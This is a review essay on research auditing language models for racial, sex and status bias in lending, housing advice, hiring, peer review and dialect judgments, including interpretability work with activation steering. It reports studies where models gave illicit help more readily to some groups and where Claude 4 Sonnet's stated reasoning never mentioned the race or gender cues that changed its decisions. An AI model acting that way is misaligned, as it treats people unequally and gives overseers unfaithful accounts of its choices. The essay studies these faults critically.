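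An earlier audit by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result. It stated each applicant's race in the prompt, and telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the racial gap in approvals but only reduced the gap in interest rates. Instructions to disregard race may work better when the prompt states the applicant's race. The difference could also be technical, because *Hidden in the Reasons* used a prompt format that at least three of its models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

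*Hidden in the Reasons* is a weak test of a hidden proxy because its prompts stated each tract's minority population as a percentage. It shows that some small models treat a stated racial composition as a reason to deny a loan, which is close to redlining, but not whether they would do the same if given only an address.

The size of the gaps may not carry over to real lending either. The prompts left out credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood. The two tracts' incomes could also differ slightly, which might account for a small part of the gap. All four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and lenders would be more likely to use larger ones.

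### Housing advice

Audits of housing advice test for racial steering, in which a model recommends different neighborhoods based on the user's race. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) was the first such audit. It tested GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in the ten largest US cities where minorities make up most of the population. The prompts varied the user's race and other characteristics, such as family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered users by race and directed minority home seekers toward neighborhoods with lower scores on an index of opportunity, which combines measures such as income and unemployment. When a prompt gave no race, the recommendations most resembled those for white users, a pattern the paper calls default whiteness.

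Jung and colleagues reused this test in their comparison of racism questionnaires with housing advice. They found that larger models tended to give more unequal advice than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models were not less biased in the safety ratings either.

Samad and colleagues tested the housing recommendations of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. They work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, so they have a stake in the subject, but they published their prompts and detailed results. Each model played a real estate agent and recommended five zip codes to a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. Some prompts added a preference: a house with a yard, a limited budget and short commute, a quiet area with good schools, or a lively one with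 nightlife.

For each model and city, the audit measured the correlation between how often a zip code came up and the share of its residents who belonged to the buyer's group. A positive correlation means the model favored areas where the buyer's group was more common. The table counts the statistically significant correlations for each group, out of 28 combinations of model and city.

| Prompt | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
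|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 6 toward own group, 0 away | 5 toward, 1 away | 6 toward, 0 away |
| Race and a preference | 6 toward, 2 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 10 toward, 1 away |
| Race and a preference, with the model first inferring the buyer's priorities | 5 toward, 0 away | 1 toward, 4 away | 10 toward, 0 away |

Most combinations showed no significant correlation, but far more did than the four or so per row expected by chance. Samad and colleagues emphasize that adding a preference usually increased the number of models that steered. By this count, the increase came from more models steering white buyers toward white areas and Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic ones. The number of models recommending Black areas to Black buyers stayed the same. Asking the model to infer the buyer's priorities, tested as a possible remedy, also had mixed effects.

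These correlations can't establish steering without a comparison between buyers. A model that sent everyone to the same mostly white zip codes would produce a positive correlation for white buyers and a negative one for Hispanic buyers, even though it treated them identically. This may partly explain the Houston results, where some models also recommended whiter areas to Black and Hispanic buyers after inferring the buyer's priorities.

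Unequal treatment was clearest for parents looking for good schools, parks and safety in Chicago. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended majority-Black zip codes on the South Side to Black parents, and many of these zip codes scored low on the opportunity index. The models recommended mainly the North Side to Hispanic and white parents and to those whose race was not given. Buyers who gave a budget and a maximum commute generally got similar advice whatever their race, except in Houston. Those criteria leave the model much less to interpret than a request for "community" does.

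A test of newer models supports that explanation. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 a list of 120 real apartments in New York and asked them for the best five. Each request stated a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. Lo varied whether the user signed with a typically white or typically Black name, or mentioned a housing voucher.

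Of 48 planned comparisons between users, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, Claude Opus 5 chose slightly cheaper apartments for voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons, covering the neighborhoods of the recommended apartments, showed no significant differences.

Lo's results don't show that newer models have stopped steering. Lo signaled race through names, which are a weaker cue than the explicit statements of race that Samad and colleagues used. The models also had to choose from a fixed list with firm requirements, which left little room for assumptions about where a user belonged. Lo makes the same point and does not extend the result to open-ended questions. The median rent on the list was 1.76 times what recent movers without rent assistance typically paid, so the list probably contained few homes in the poorest neighborhoods.

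### Rankings of places

Unlike these audits, the study by Kerche and colleagues covers the vaguer judgments people make about places, such as where the residents are smart or happy. Its 20.3 million forced comparisons included 311 questions of this kind, some about neighborhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers asked about each pair of places once in each order. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model rejected it both times.

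When Kerche and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini where people are more beautiful, it favored neighborhoods with more white or affluent residents. The pattern was the same when they asked where people are uglier, smellier or more ignorant. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* makes a stronger claim, that the neighborhood rankings closely align with social and racial divides. Kerche and colleagues read the pattern from maps and did not calculate how strongly the rankings correlated with race or income, so it is hard to separate the effect of race from that of income.

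When the model compared countries, ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions about people, such as who is uglier or stupider, and least common for questions about society, such as which country is safer. Kerche and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from training on human feedback. If so, that training has mostly suppressed answers to questions that few people would seriously ask, and has done less to suppress answers about which place is safer, which a traveler or home buyer might well ask.

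Kerche and colleagues sort the biases they see into five types. In one, which they call proxy bias, the model substitutes something countable for a quality that is hard to measure, such as Michelin stars for good food. They attribute the beauty rankings to stereotypes instead. Proxy bias in this sense differs from the use of a proxy for a protected group, but the same substitute can serve as both kinds of proxy. When they asked which US states have happier populations, the ranking resembled maps of income and life expectancy, with the states of the Deep South at the bottom. Those states also have some of the country's largest shares of Black residents, so a relocation service that used such a ranking would put many Black communities near the end of its list. Kerche and colleagues describe their account of proxy bias as interpretive, and they have not yet tested whether income or life expectancy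 explains the ranking.

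## What do audits find about occupations, schools and employers?

Language models respond to the prestige of a person's job, employer or university, though usually only slightly, and they sometimes favor the less prestigious person. Most of the audits that found this didn't check whether the preference disadvantages a protected group. The main exception is a lending study that compared graduates of a historically Black university with graduates of a university that has almost no Black students.

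### Who does which jobs

An occupation can be a proxy for sex because men and women tend to do different work. The table uses October 2026 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column combines the percentages with the total numbers of employed men (86.0 million) and women (78.2 million).

| Type of work | Share of employed men | Share of employed women | Women as a share of these workers |
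|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and finance | 20.2% | 18.7% | 46% |
| Professional | 20.6% | 30.8% | 58% |
| Service | 12.8% | 19.6% | 58% |
| Sales and office | 14.0% | 23.1% | 60% |
| All other work, such as construction, production and transportation | 32.4% | 7.8% | 18% |

A preference for prestigious work doesn't necessarily hurt women. If a model favored professionals over everyone else by 10 percentage points, women would be about one point ahead, given the composition gap of 10.2 points. If it marked down the mostly manual jobs in the last row by 10 points, men would be about 2.5 points behind. But the jobs within each row vary widely. Nurses and software developers are both professionals, so a model that preferred developers to nurses could put women at a disadvantage.

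Occupation is also correlated with race. *U.S. occupational segregation by race, ethnicity, and gender*, a factsheet from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, describes research showing that Black men are underrepresented in high-wage jobs, including most management and professional ones, and overrepresented in low-wage service jobs. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for education. A model that favored high-wage occupations would therefore tend to disadvantage Black men even if it also took every applicant's education into account.

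### Is work valued less when women do it?

A model might rank mostly female occupations lower because people already do. According to devaluation theory, as Mandel (2013) describes it, people place less value on skills they associate with women than on skills they associate with men, so an occupation's pay falls as women enter it. According to queuing theory, the low pay comes first, because employers prefer to hire men, men take the better-paid jobs, and women get what is left.

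Levanon, England and Allison (2009), in *Occupational Feminization and Pay*, tested the devaluation and queuing theories with US census data from 1950 to 2000. They compared each occupation with itself at different dates, so permanent differences between occupations, such as how dangerous the work is, couldn't explain the results. They found substantial evidence for devaluation and very little for queuing. Their method is less able to rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, such as a new machine that made a job both easier to enter and worse paid.

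A later study, *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction*, found that the link between an occupation's share of women and its pay had faded by 2015 and was no longer statistically significant. After accounting for education, however, the pay penalty for occupations with more women had grown. The simpler comparison hid this penalty because women had moved into occupations that require more education, and the pay advantage of those occupations had risen.

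Controlling for pay can therefore hide discrimination. A model that ranked jobs strictly by salary would pass an audit that compared equally paid occupations, but its ranking would reproduce any undervaluation of women's work in the salaries.

### How models treat people in different jobs

In Liu's embezzlement case, DeepSeek V3.1 was the only model that showed more bias than people. It sentenced a doctor to about a year more than a receptionist, while people in an earlier experiment gave high-status defendants about eight months more. The comparison is rough because the human experiment used a different case. A harsher sentence for the doctor may also be defensible, since a doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust.

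Liu also tested the effect of an employer's prestige in a discrimination lawsuit by its employees. The models awarded the employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious, compared with about three times in research on human juries. The highest ratio, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, depends heavily on one award of $325 million. Gemini's awards averaged $74.5 million against the prestigious company and $24.3 million against the ordinary one. Each average covers ten answers, so the $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because it alone would have raised the other average above $32 million. Without it, the prestigious company's average would be about $47 million and the ratio just under two. A prestigious company may also seem richer, which can be a legitimate reason for higher punitive damages.

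The prestige of an expert witness mattered less. Switching the expert's university between Yale and Ohio State changed the models' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, while people's ratings changed by 1.5 points. Liu didn't vary anyone's race or sex, so all these results concern only status.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested whether a user's job affects how readily a model helps with something illegal. They wrote requests based on court judgments from China and the United States and added the user's occupation, from a list of 44 for China and 48 for the United States. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were all more likely to help users in less prestigious jobs.

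The effect seems small. For GPT-4o, each point of occupational prestige raised the log-odds of a safe answer by 0.002. If the prestige scale runs from 0 to 100, a 50-point difference would multiply the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.11, and raise a safe-answer rate of 57% to about 59%. Who is worse off is also debatable. Wang and colleagues argue that unlawful advice exposes people in low-status jobs to legal risk, though some of those users would presumably welcome the help.

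When the prompts stated the user's race instead, GPT-4o and o3-mini gave illicit help to nonwhite Americans about four percentage points more often than to white Americans, which is a response to race itself rather than to a proxy. They showed no significant difference by stated sex. Wang and colleagues compared the answers for occupations with prestige but not with the workers' race or sex, so their occupation result doesn't show that any protected group is affected.

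### When the vacancy has the status

The prestige of the job might also change which applicants a model favors. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to choose between candidates who differed only in which part of China they came from. The tasks included filling a low-, a middle- and a high-prestige job. The researchers tested every pair of China's 34 provinces and other top-level regions in both orders, and scored each region by the share of its comparisons it won.

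If a model ranked all 34 regions and always chose the candidate from the higher-ranked one, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.30. The actual standard deviation, averaged over the six models, was 0.27 for the low-prestige job, 0.26 for the middle one and 0.28 for the high one. The models therefore came close to applying a strict ranking of regions whatever the job's prestige. Because the choices were forced, this consistency doesn't mean that the preferences were strong.

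Regions with larger economies tended to rank higher, and scores in the job tasks had an average correlation of 0.76 with regional GDP across the 31 mainland regions. China's smallest regional economies include Tibet and Ningxia, which have large Tibetan and Hui Muslim populations, so favoring larger economies could well disadvantage ethnic minorities. Di and colleagues didn't test for this or have human recruiters make the same choices.

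### Universities as a proxy for race

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, provide the most direct evidence that a preference among universities can disadvantage a racial group. They gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications, based on the statistics of real ones, and asked what interest rate to offer. Some prompts stated that the applicant was Black or white. Others left out race and said the applicant attended either Howard, a historically Black university where about 1% of students are white, or Brigham Young University (BYU), where fewer than 1% are Black. The table shows the average extra interest in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

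| Model | Black applicants, compared with white | Howard graduates, compared with BYU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 |

On average, naming the university produced a gap of 9 basis points, half the 18 produced by stating race. On the average loan of $285,000, 12 basis points cost about $340 in the first year. Cook and Kazinnik's human benchmark is a study of real mortgages in which Black borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more than white borrowers, or 6.5 after adjusting for their finances. The university gap exceeded 6.5 basis points in three of the five models.

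The two universities differ in more than race, which seriously weakens the comparison. About 99% of BYU's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and a model might associate that church with thrift. Testing several historically Black universities against others with similar graduates would help separate race from religion. The models also date from mid-2024, and they quoted different rates for the two universities in only 7% to 51% of the applications, depending on the model.

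A penalty for attending a particular university may have little effect on a racial group's average, even if attendance predicts race almost perfectly. If 10% of Black borrowers and no white borrowers had attended a university with a penalty of 12 basis points, the average gap between Black and white borrowers would be 1.2 basis points, though each borrower who had attended would still pay the full 12.

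### University prestige in peer review

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as a journal editor and a reviewer for ten published scientific papers. They replaced the real authors with invented ones from Harvard, Stanford or two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The invented names suggested different sexes and races. The researchers ran the experiment between December 2024 and February 2025 and collected 402,500 responses.

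The editor scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0% lower on quality, and the reviewer scored them 0.6% lower. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, up from a baseline of 6.7%, though the evidence for that increase was weak. Sex and race on their own changed no outcome by more than 0.3%.

The researchers found a larger difference when they combined prestige and sex. The gap in rejection recommendations between women and men was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The model treated a woman's university differently from a man's, so it was responding to sex as well as status. The result doesn't show that the general preference for prestigious universities disadvantages women, because that also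 depends on how many women work at each kind of university.

Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered acceptance rates for authors from top institutions, so human reviewers also seem to favor prestige. The audit had no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether the model's preference is stronger or weaker than theirs. The audited papers had all been good enough for a leading journal, and prestige might matter more for borderline work.

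### Prestige or country?

A preference for famous universities might really be a preference for rich countries. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, scored candidates from 0 to 10 for graduate places, research jobs, business loans and other opportunities. The candidates had the same credentials and differed in their names and universities. These are the average scores:

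| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| More prestigious | MIT: 7.76 | National Autonomous University of Mexico: 7.53 |
| Less prestigious | Framingham State University: 7.47 | University of Guayaquil, Ecuador: 7.45 |

Prestige added 0.19 points on average across countries, and being in the United States added 0.13 on average across prestige levels. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters more than country. A simpler explanation may be that the models rated MIT especially highly. The other three universities were within 0.08 points of one another, and the difference between the Mexican university and Framingham State was too small to distinguish from chance.

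In a related experiment with the same models, names that suggested English-speaking, Latino or Arab origins made no significant difference. An audit that changed only names would therefore have missed the preference among universities. That preference could disadvantage Latin American applicants, since they are more likely to have studied in Latin America, but the university experiment measured only the models' response to the university and its country.

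Models can also favor people from poorer countries. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a résumé with one of two people. One lived in the Global North, a group of mostly rich countries, and the other in the Global South. GPT-4o chose the person in the South 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%. Two small models favored the North, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing the person in the South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%.

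The large models mostly favored people in poorer countries. They nearly always chose people in very poor countries such as Rwanda and Uganda, and chose people in rich countries of the Global South, such as Qatar, much less often. In an earlier email experiment, real academics were less willing to send an article when the requester's name was Nigerian or Pakistani than when it was German. The large models leaned the opposite way from these academics, although the two experiments differ a good deal. Country of residence is also a closer proxy for national origin than most neutral categories.

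The contrast with the university scores probably comes from the difference in tasks. A professor with one article to give away may reasonably consider who needs it most, while an admissions committee looks for the best candidate. The preference also appeared only because the article was scarce. When AlDahoul and colleagues gave each model a single request in a pilot test, every model approved it, wherever the requester lived.

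### Was prestige informative in these tasks?

The prestige of a school or employer can be useful evidence when a recruiter knows little else about an applicant, because a selective university has already screened its students and a demanding employer has already tested its staff. A preference for prestige would then rest on a sound inference, even if it disadvantaged some groups.

Howell and colleagues argue that affiliation couldn't have been evidence of quality in their audit, because the papers were identical whichever university the prompt named. That is true of everything a reviewer can read in the paper, but an author's university might still predict things the reviewer can't see, such as how carefully the author collected the data. The results by field don't fit that explanation well. Howell and colleagues suggest that affiliation is a better guide to research capacity in biology,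 which often needs expensive laboratories, than in the social sciences, where reviewers can more often check claims against public data. Yet the editor's penalty for less prestigious universities was larger in the social sciences (1.7%) than in biology (1.1%).

A model's associations with prestige can also be inaccurate. Howell and colleagues asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent 8,000 academic résumés. In these résumés, people at Harvard and Stanford had tenure far more often than people at the two public universities, although tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. The résumés also showed 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women with tenure, compared with 53.7% and 40.8% nationally. Because a different model wrote the reviews, these results are only suggestive evidence about why those reviews favored prestige.

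Another experiment by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, in which candidates had published either in *Nature* or in an obscure journal, provides better evidence of inference. MIT candidates scored 0.53 points higher than candidates from Guayaquil when the journal was obscure, but only 0.15 points higher when it was *Nature*. A model that used the university to guess at ability would behave this way, because it would have less to guess about a candidate with a paper in *Nature*. The scores may also have been approaching the top of the range the models normally use, which would shrink the difference even without such inference.

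The lending results are mixed. When Cook and Kazinnik's prompts gave only a credit score and a university, Llama 3.1 8B charged Howard graduates 42 basis points more. Adding income, debts and loan size cut the gap to 4, as one would expect if the model was using the university to guess applicants' finances. But the same information raised Llama 3.1 70B's gap from 1 basis point to 16, which that explanation doesn't account for.

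These experiments show that prestige changed the models' choices, but not how much weight it deserved, because none of them compared those choices with real outcomes, such as whether Howard and BYU graduates with the same finances repay their loans equally often.

### The experiment still to run

None of these audits measured whether models value an occupation less when more of its workers are women or Black. Wang and colleagues came closest, since they tested dozens of occupations and only needed to add each one's gender and racial composition to their analysis. Prestige is an unreliable substitute for composition, because some mostly female professions are prestigious and models also rank jobs low for other reasons, as they did with immigration agents.

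A suitable experiment would use several hundred occupations for which labor statistics give the shares of women and of Black workers. With 48 occupations, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between either share and a model's scores. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the same reliability takes about 194 occupations.

The model would score each occupation and then choose between tenants or job applicants who differ only in occupation. The researchers would test whether the scores and choices track each occupation's demographic makeup, with and without controls for pay, education and prestige. They could also compare pairs of occupations with similar pay, such as paralegals, who are mostly women, and electricians, who are mostly men. If the model favored applicants from the mostly male occupation across many such pairs, for jobs that used neither applicant's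 skills, pay could not explain the preference.

Researchers should give human recruiters the same choices, to see whether the model adds to existing bias or only repeats it. They would also need data on the occupations of men and women, and of Black and white people, in a real pool of applicants. Without that data, they could show that a model undervalues women's work, but not how many women would lose a job or a home because of it.

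## Can a model whose answers look even still hold the biased association?

A model whose answers look even can still hold the biased association. Some language models rate applicants with Black names as highly as applicants with white names, or higher, yet rate a text lower when the same content is written in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. An audit that changes only names would miss this. Researchers have also found information about race inside models whose decisions showed no racial gap. It is much less certain that this information affects decisions in ordinary use.

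The usual explanation is that training discourages only the bias that human judges notice. The same explanation is given for models that score well on racism questionnaires but give unequal housing advice. Few judges would notice a slightly lower score for someone who writes "I be so happy". The association from pretraining can therefore remain and affect the model's answers through dialect, or perhaps through an occupation or a neighborhood.

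### Names and dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It showed the models tweets in African American English and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the writers without mentioning race.

The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. They linked it most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. No real court would decide a case this way, but the experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision.

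When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the newer models gave favorable descriptions. To see what training on human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. The table shows how favorable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
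| The person is African American | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The person writes in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The comparison covers one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways, but it fits the explanation that training corrects the visible cue. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Feedback may even increase the bias, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American English lower.

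Newer models show the same contrast. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. On average, the models labeled people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with white names, but labeled writers of African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than writers of standard English. Both differences ran in the same direction in all 19 models. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the bias against dialect uncorrected.

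The dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions and had no informal standard English for comparison, so part of the gap may be due to casual writing. Hofmann and colleagues checked for this kind of explanation by testing noisy text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not account for their results.

Models do not always suppress a bias when the group becomes visible. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against African American English grew when a model rated both dialect versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking applicants. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects. However, naming a dialect may not trigger the caution that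 models have learned about race, because it does not name a race.

Researchers who look for small differences beneath a model's answers can also mistake unfamiliarity for prejudice. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten models were to describe a tenant, neighbor or roommate with various adjectives. On average, negative adjectives became more likely when the person wrote in African American English or Nigerian Pidgin. But with Pidgin, "reliable" rose more than "unreliable" for tenants, and "loud" and "quiet" rose about equally for roommates. Both varieties were also much harder for the models to predict than standard English, so some of the shift may come from uncertainty about the text rather than from a stereotype. These shifts in likelihood were only modestly larger than those caused by changing a person's favorite color.

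### How researchers read and steer a concept

As a model processes text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list at every layer, one of the dozens of stages between input and output. These numbers are its activations. To find out how a model represents a concept such as expertise, researchers can:

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ mainly in that concept, such as sentences by experts and sentences by novices.
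2. Record the activations at one layer and average them for each set.
3. Subtract the novice average from the expert average. The result, *e*, is a direction that runs from novice to expert.
4. Measure how far the activations for a new prompt, *h*, lie along that direction.

The formula for the fourth step is:

- score = (*h* · *e*) / ‖*e*‖

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖*e*‖ is the length of *e*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If *e* were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and a prompt with activations (2, 1) would score (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

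A score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that it affects the answer. Activation steering tests whether it can. Researchers add a multiple, *α*, of the direction while the model is running:

- steered activations = *h* + *α* × *e*

With *α* = 2, the activations in the example become (8, 9) and the score rises from 2 to 12. If the model then hires more applicants, changing the activations along this direction can affect its hiring decisions.

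### Perceived expertise and hiring

Fuentes and Mueller built an expertise direction in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." The direction passed a basic check, since in nearly all of the 20 professions they tested, users scored higher on it when they said they worked in the field they were asking about than when they named an unrelated job.

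A user's stated race or income also changed the score, but not always against the groups one might expect. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and comparatively low scores to white men. An audit of the answers' reading level would have missed most of the racial differences.

Fuentes and Mueller then had the models decide whether to hire IT applicants, using 111 résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes. These are the hiring rates with and without steering:

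| Model | Steered toward novice | No steering | Steered toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering toward novice lowered hiring in all three models, while steering toward expert made no difference in Gemma-2-9B. The direction can clearly affect hiring, but there is little evidence that it normally determines who gets hired. The applicants Llama-3-8B rejected without steering often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. The score also predicted reading level poorly, since Gemma-2-9B tended to give low-income users simpler answers despite their high scores.

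The hiring test did not reveal a hidden racial or gender bias either. Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals differed between groups in this task, but their detailed results show no significant difference by race or sex in hiring rates or expertise scores. Their evidence of group differences comes from the career questions, where users stated their race, gender or income.

### Mortgage decisions with even approval rates

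Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typically white in one and typically Black in the other. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It reached different decisions within only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

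The model's activations still differed between Black and white names. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Near its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the activations.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white names and steered them toward the average for Black names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering in later layers had little effect. But when they took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, ten times the difference reversed every approval. They conclude that the late layers still carry information that could change a decision, and that the model has learned not to use it there. The difference from layer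 46 was also much longer than those from the middle layers, which may be why a smaller multiple was enough.

They also checked whether any change of name would have the same effect. Differences between two sets of white names, or two sets of Black names, reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original difference had something to do with race. However, the same-race differences were also much smaller, so they pushed the model less. A fairer comparison would scale all the differences to the same length.

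Tripathy and Buckmann describe the hidden bias as asymmetric because steering denied applications with Black names toward the white average produced few approvals. But comparing this result with the one for approved applications with white names changes the starting decision as well as the race. Steering denied applications with white names toward the Black average also produced few approvals, so the model may be easier to push toward denial than toward approval. A matched test would steer approved applications with Black names toward the white average and count the denials. The paper describes this test, but its written account of the result is unclear.

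The direction of the asymmetry varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B, which also treated the two groups evenly in its answers, was easier to steer on applications with Black names. Steering Llama-3.1-8B disrupted its answers but didn't reliably reverse its decisions. These results don't establish a general hidden bias against Black borrowers.

Changing an applicant's name shifts the activations by about the average difference, while steering shifted them by 40 times that amount. Tripathy and Buckmann's first experiment had already tested a shift about as large as a name change causes, and it changed very few decisions, about equally in both directions. Steering showed that a much larger shift could make the model deny loans, but it gave no evidence that the model was denying loans because of race.

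### When a realistic prompt brings out a gap

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to choose applicants for interviews and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, racial gaps in four open models were about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

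All of these gaps favored Black applicants over white ones, and smaller gaps favored women over men. Meta's description praised diversity, but removing that language made little difference. The racial gap with Meta's details disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a model, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a paragraph about the company.

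Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy by removing applicants' names and adding membership in an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points in one model. Several of the models in Cook and Kazinnik's lending study instead charged Howard graduates more interest, so even the direction of a preference may not carry over from one task to another.

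The models' explanations revealed none of this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the signal of race or gender, but its reasoning on those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

The best evidence that the models were using race came from removing information. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find directions for race and gender in the models' activations, then set every applicant's activations along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates mostly disappeared, including those between colleges. This edit only removed a difference that the model had produced itself, unlike a push of 40 times the natural difference. Something along those directions must have contributed to the gaps, although the edit may have removed more than race and gender.

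### What would show that a model uses the association?

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't determine its answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four image-reading models pictures of workers whose sex was not visible. When asked what the worker was doing, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning the worker's sex. When told to guess, all four called most of the babysitters male, even though the models' activations leaned female for some of the babysitter images.

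Removing a difference, or replacing activations with ones from another real prompt, is more informative than exaggerating the difference. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used replacement on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with good or bad things, such as a wallet or a revolver, it gave "black" the bad one 97.3% of the time. This fell to 71.2% when the researchers replaced its activations for the two words with activations from a prompt that was explicitly about race.

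Sun and colleagues conclude that training had made the model less likely to notice race, so its safeguards did not activate. This differs from the idea that a model recognizes race and suppresses its judgment. Their result is good evidence that the safeguards depend on recognizing race, but weaker evidence of racial bias. A model that reads "black" as a color may pair it with guilt or a weapon without making a judgment about Black people.

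An auditor could use the same methods to test whether a preference among occupations depends on sex. In the shortlisting example, the model shortlisted 60% of developers and 30% of home health aides, although the applications didn't state anyone's sex. The auditor could find a direction for sex from prompts that use first names, check that aides score as more female, and then set every application to the midpoint. If the model then shortlisted 55% of developers and 35% of aides, the gap would have shrunk from 30 points to 20, which would suggest that about a third of the preference depended on inferred sex.

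The auditor would need to repeat the edit along random directions, changing the activations by the same amount. If those edits shrank the gap just as much, the first edit had probably only disrupted the model. It would also help to test new occupations and realistic prompts, and to check that the edited model still recognized relevant skills.

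## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

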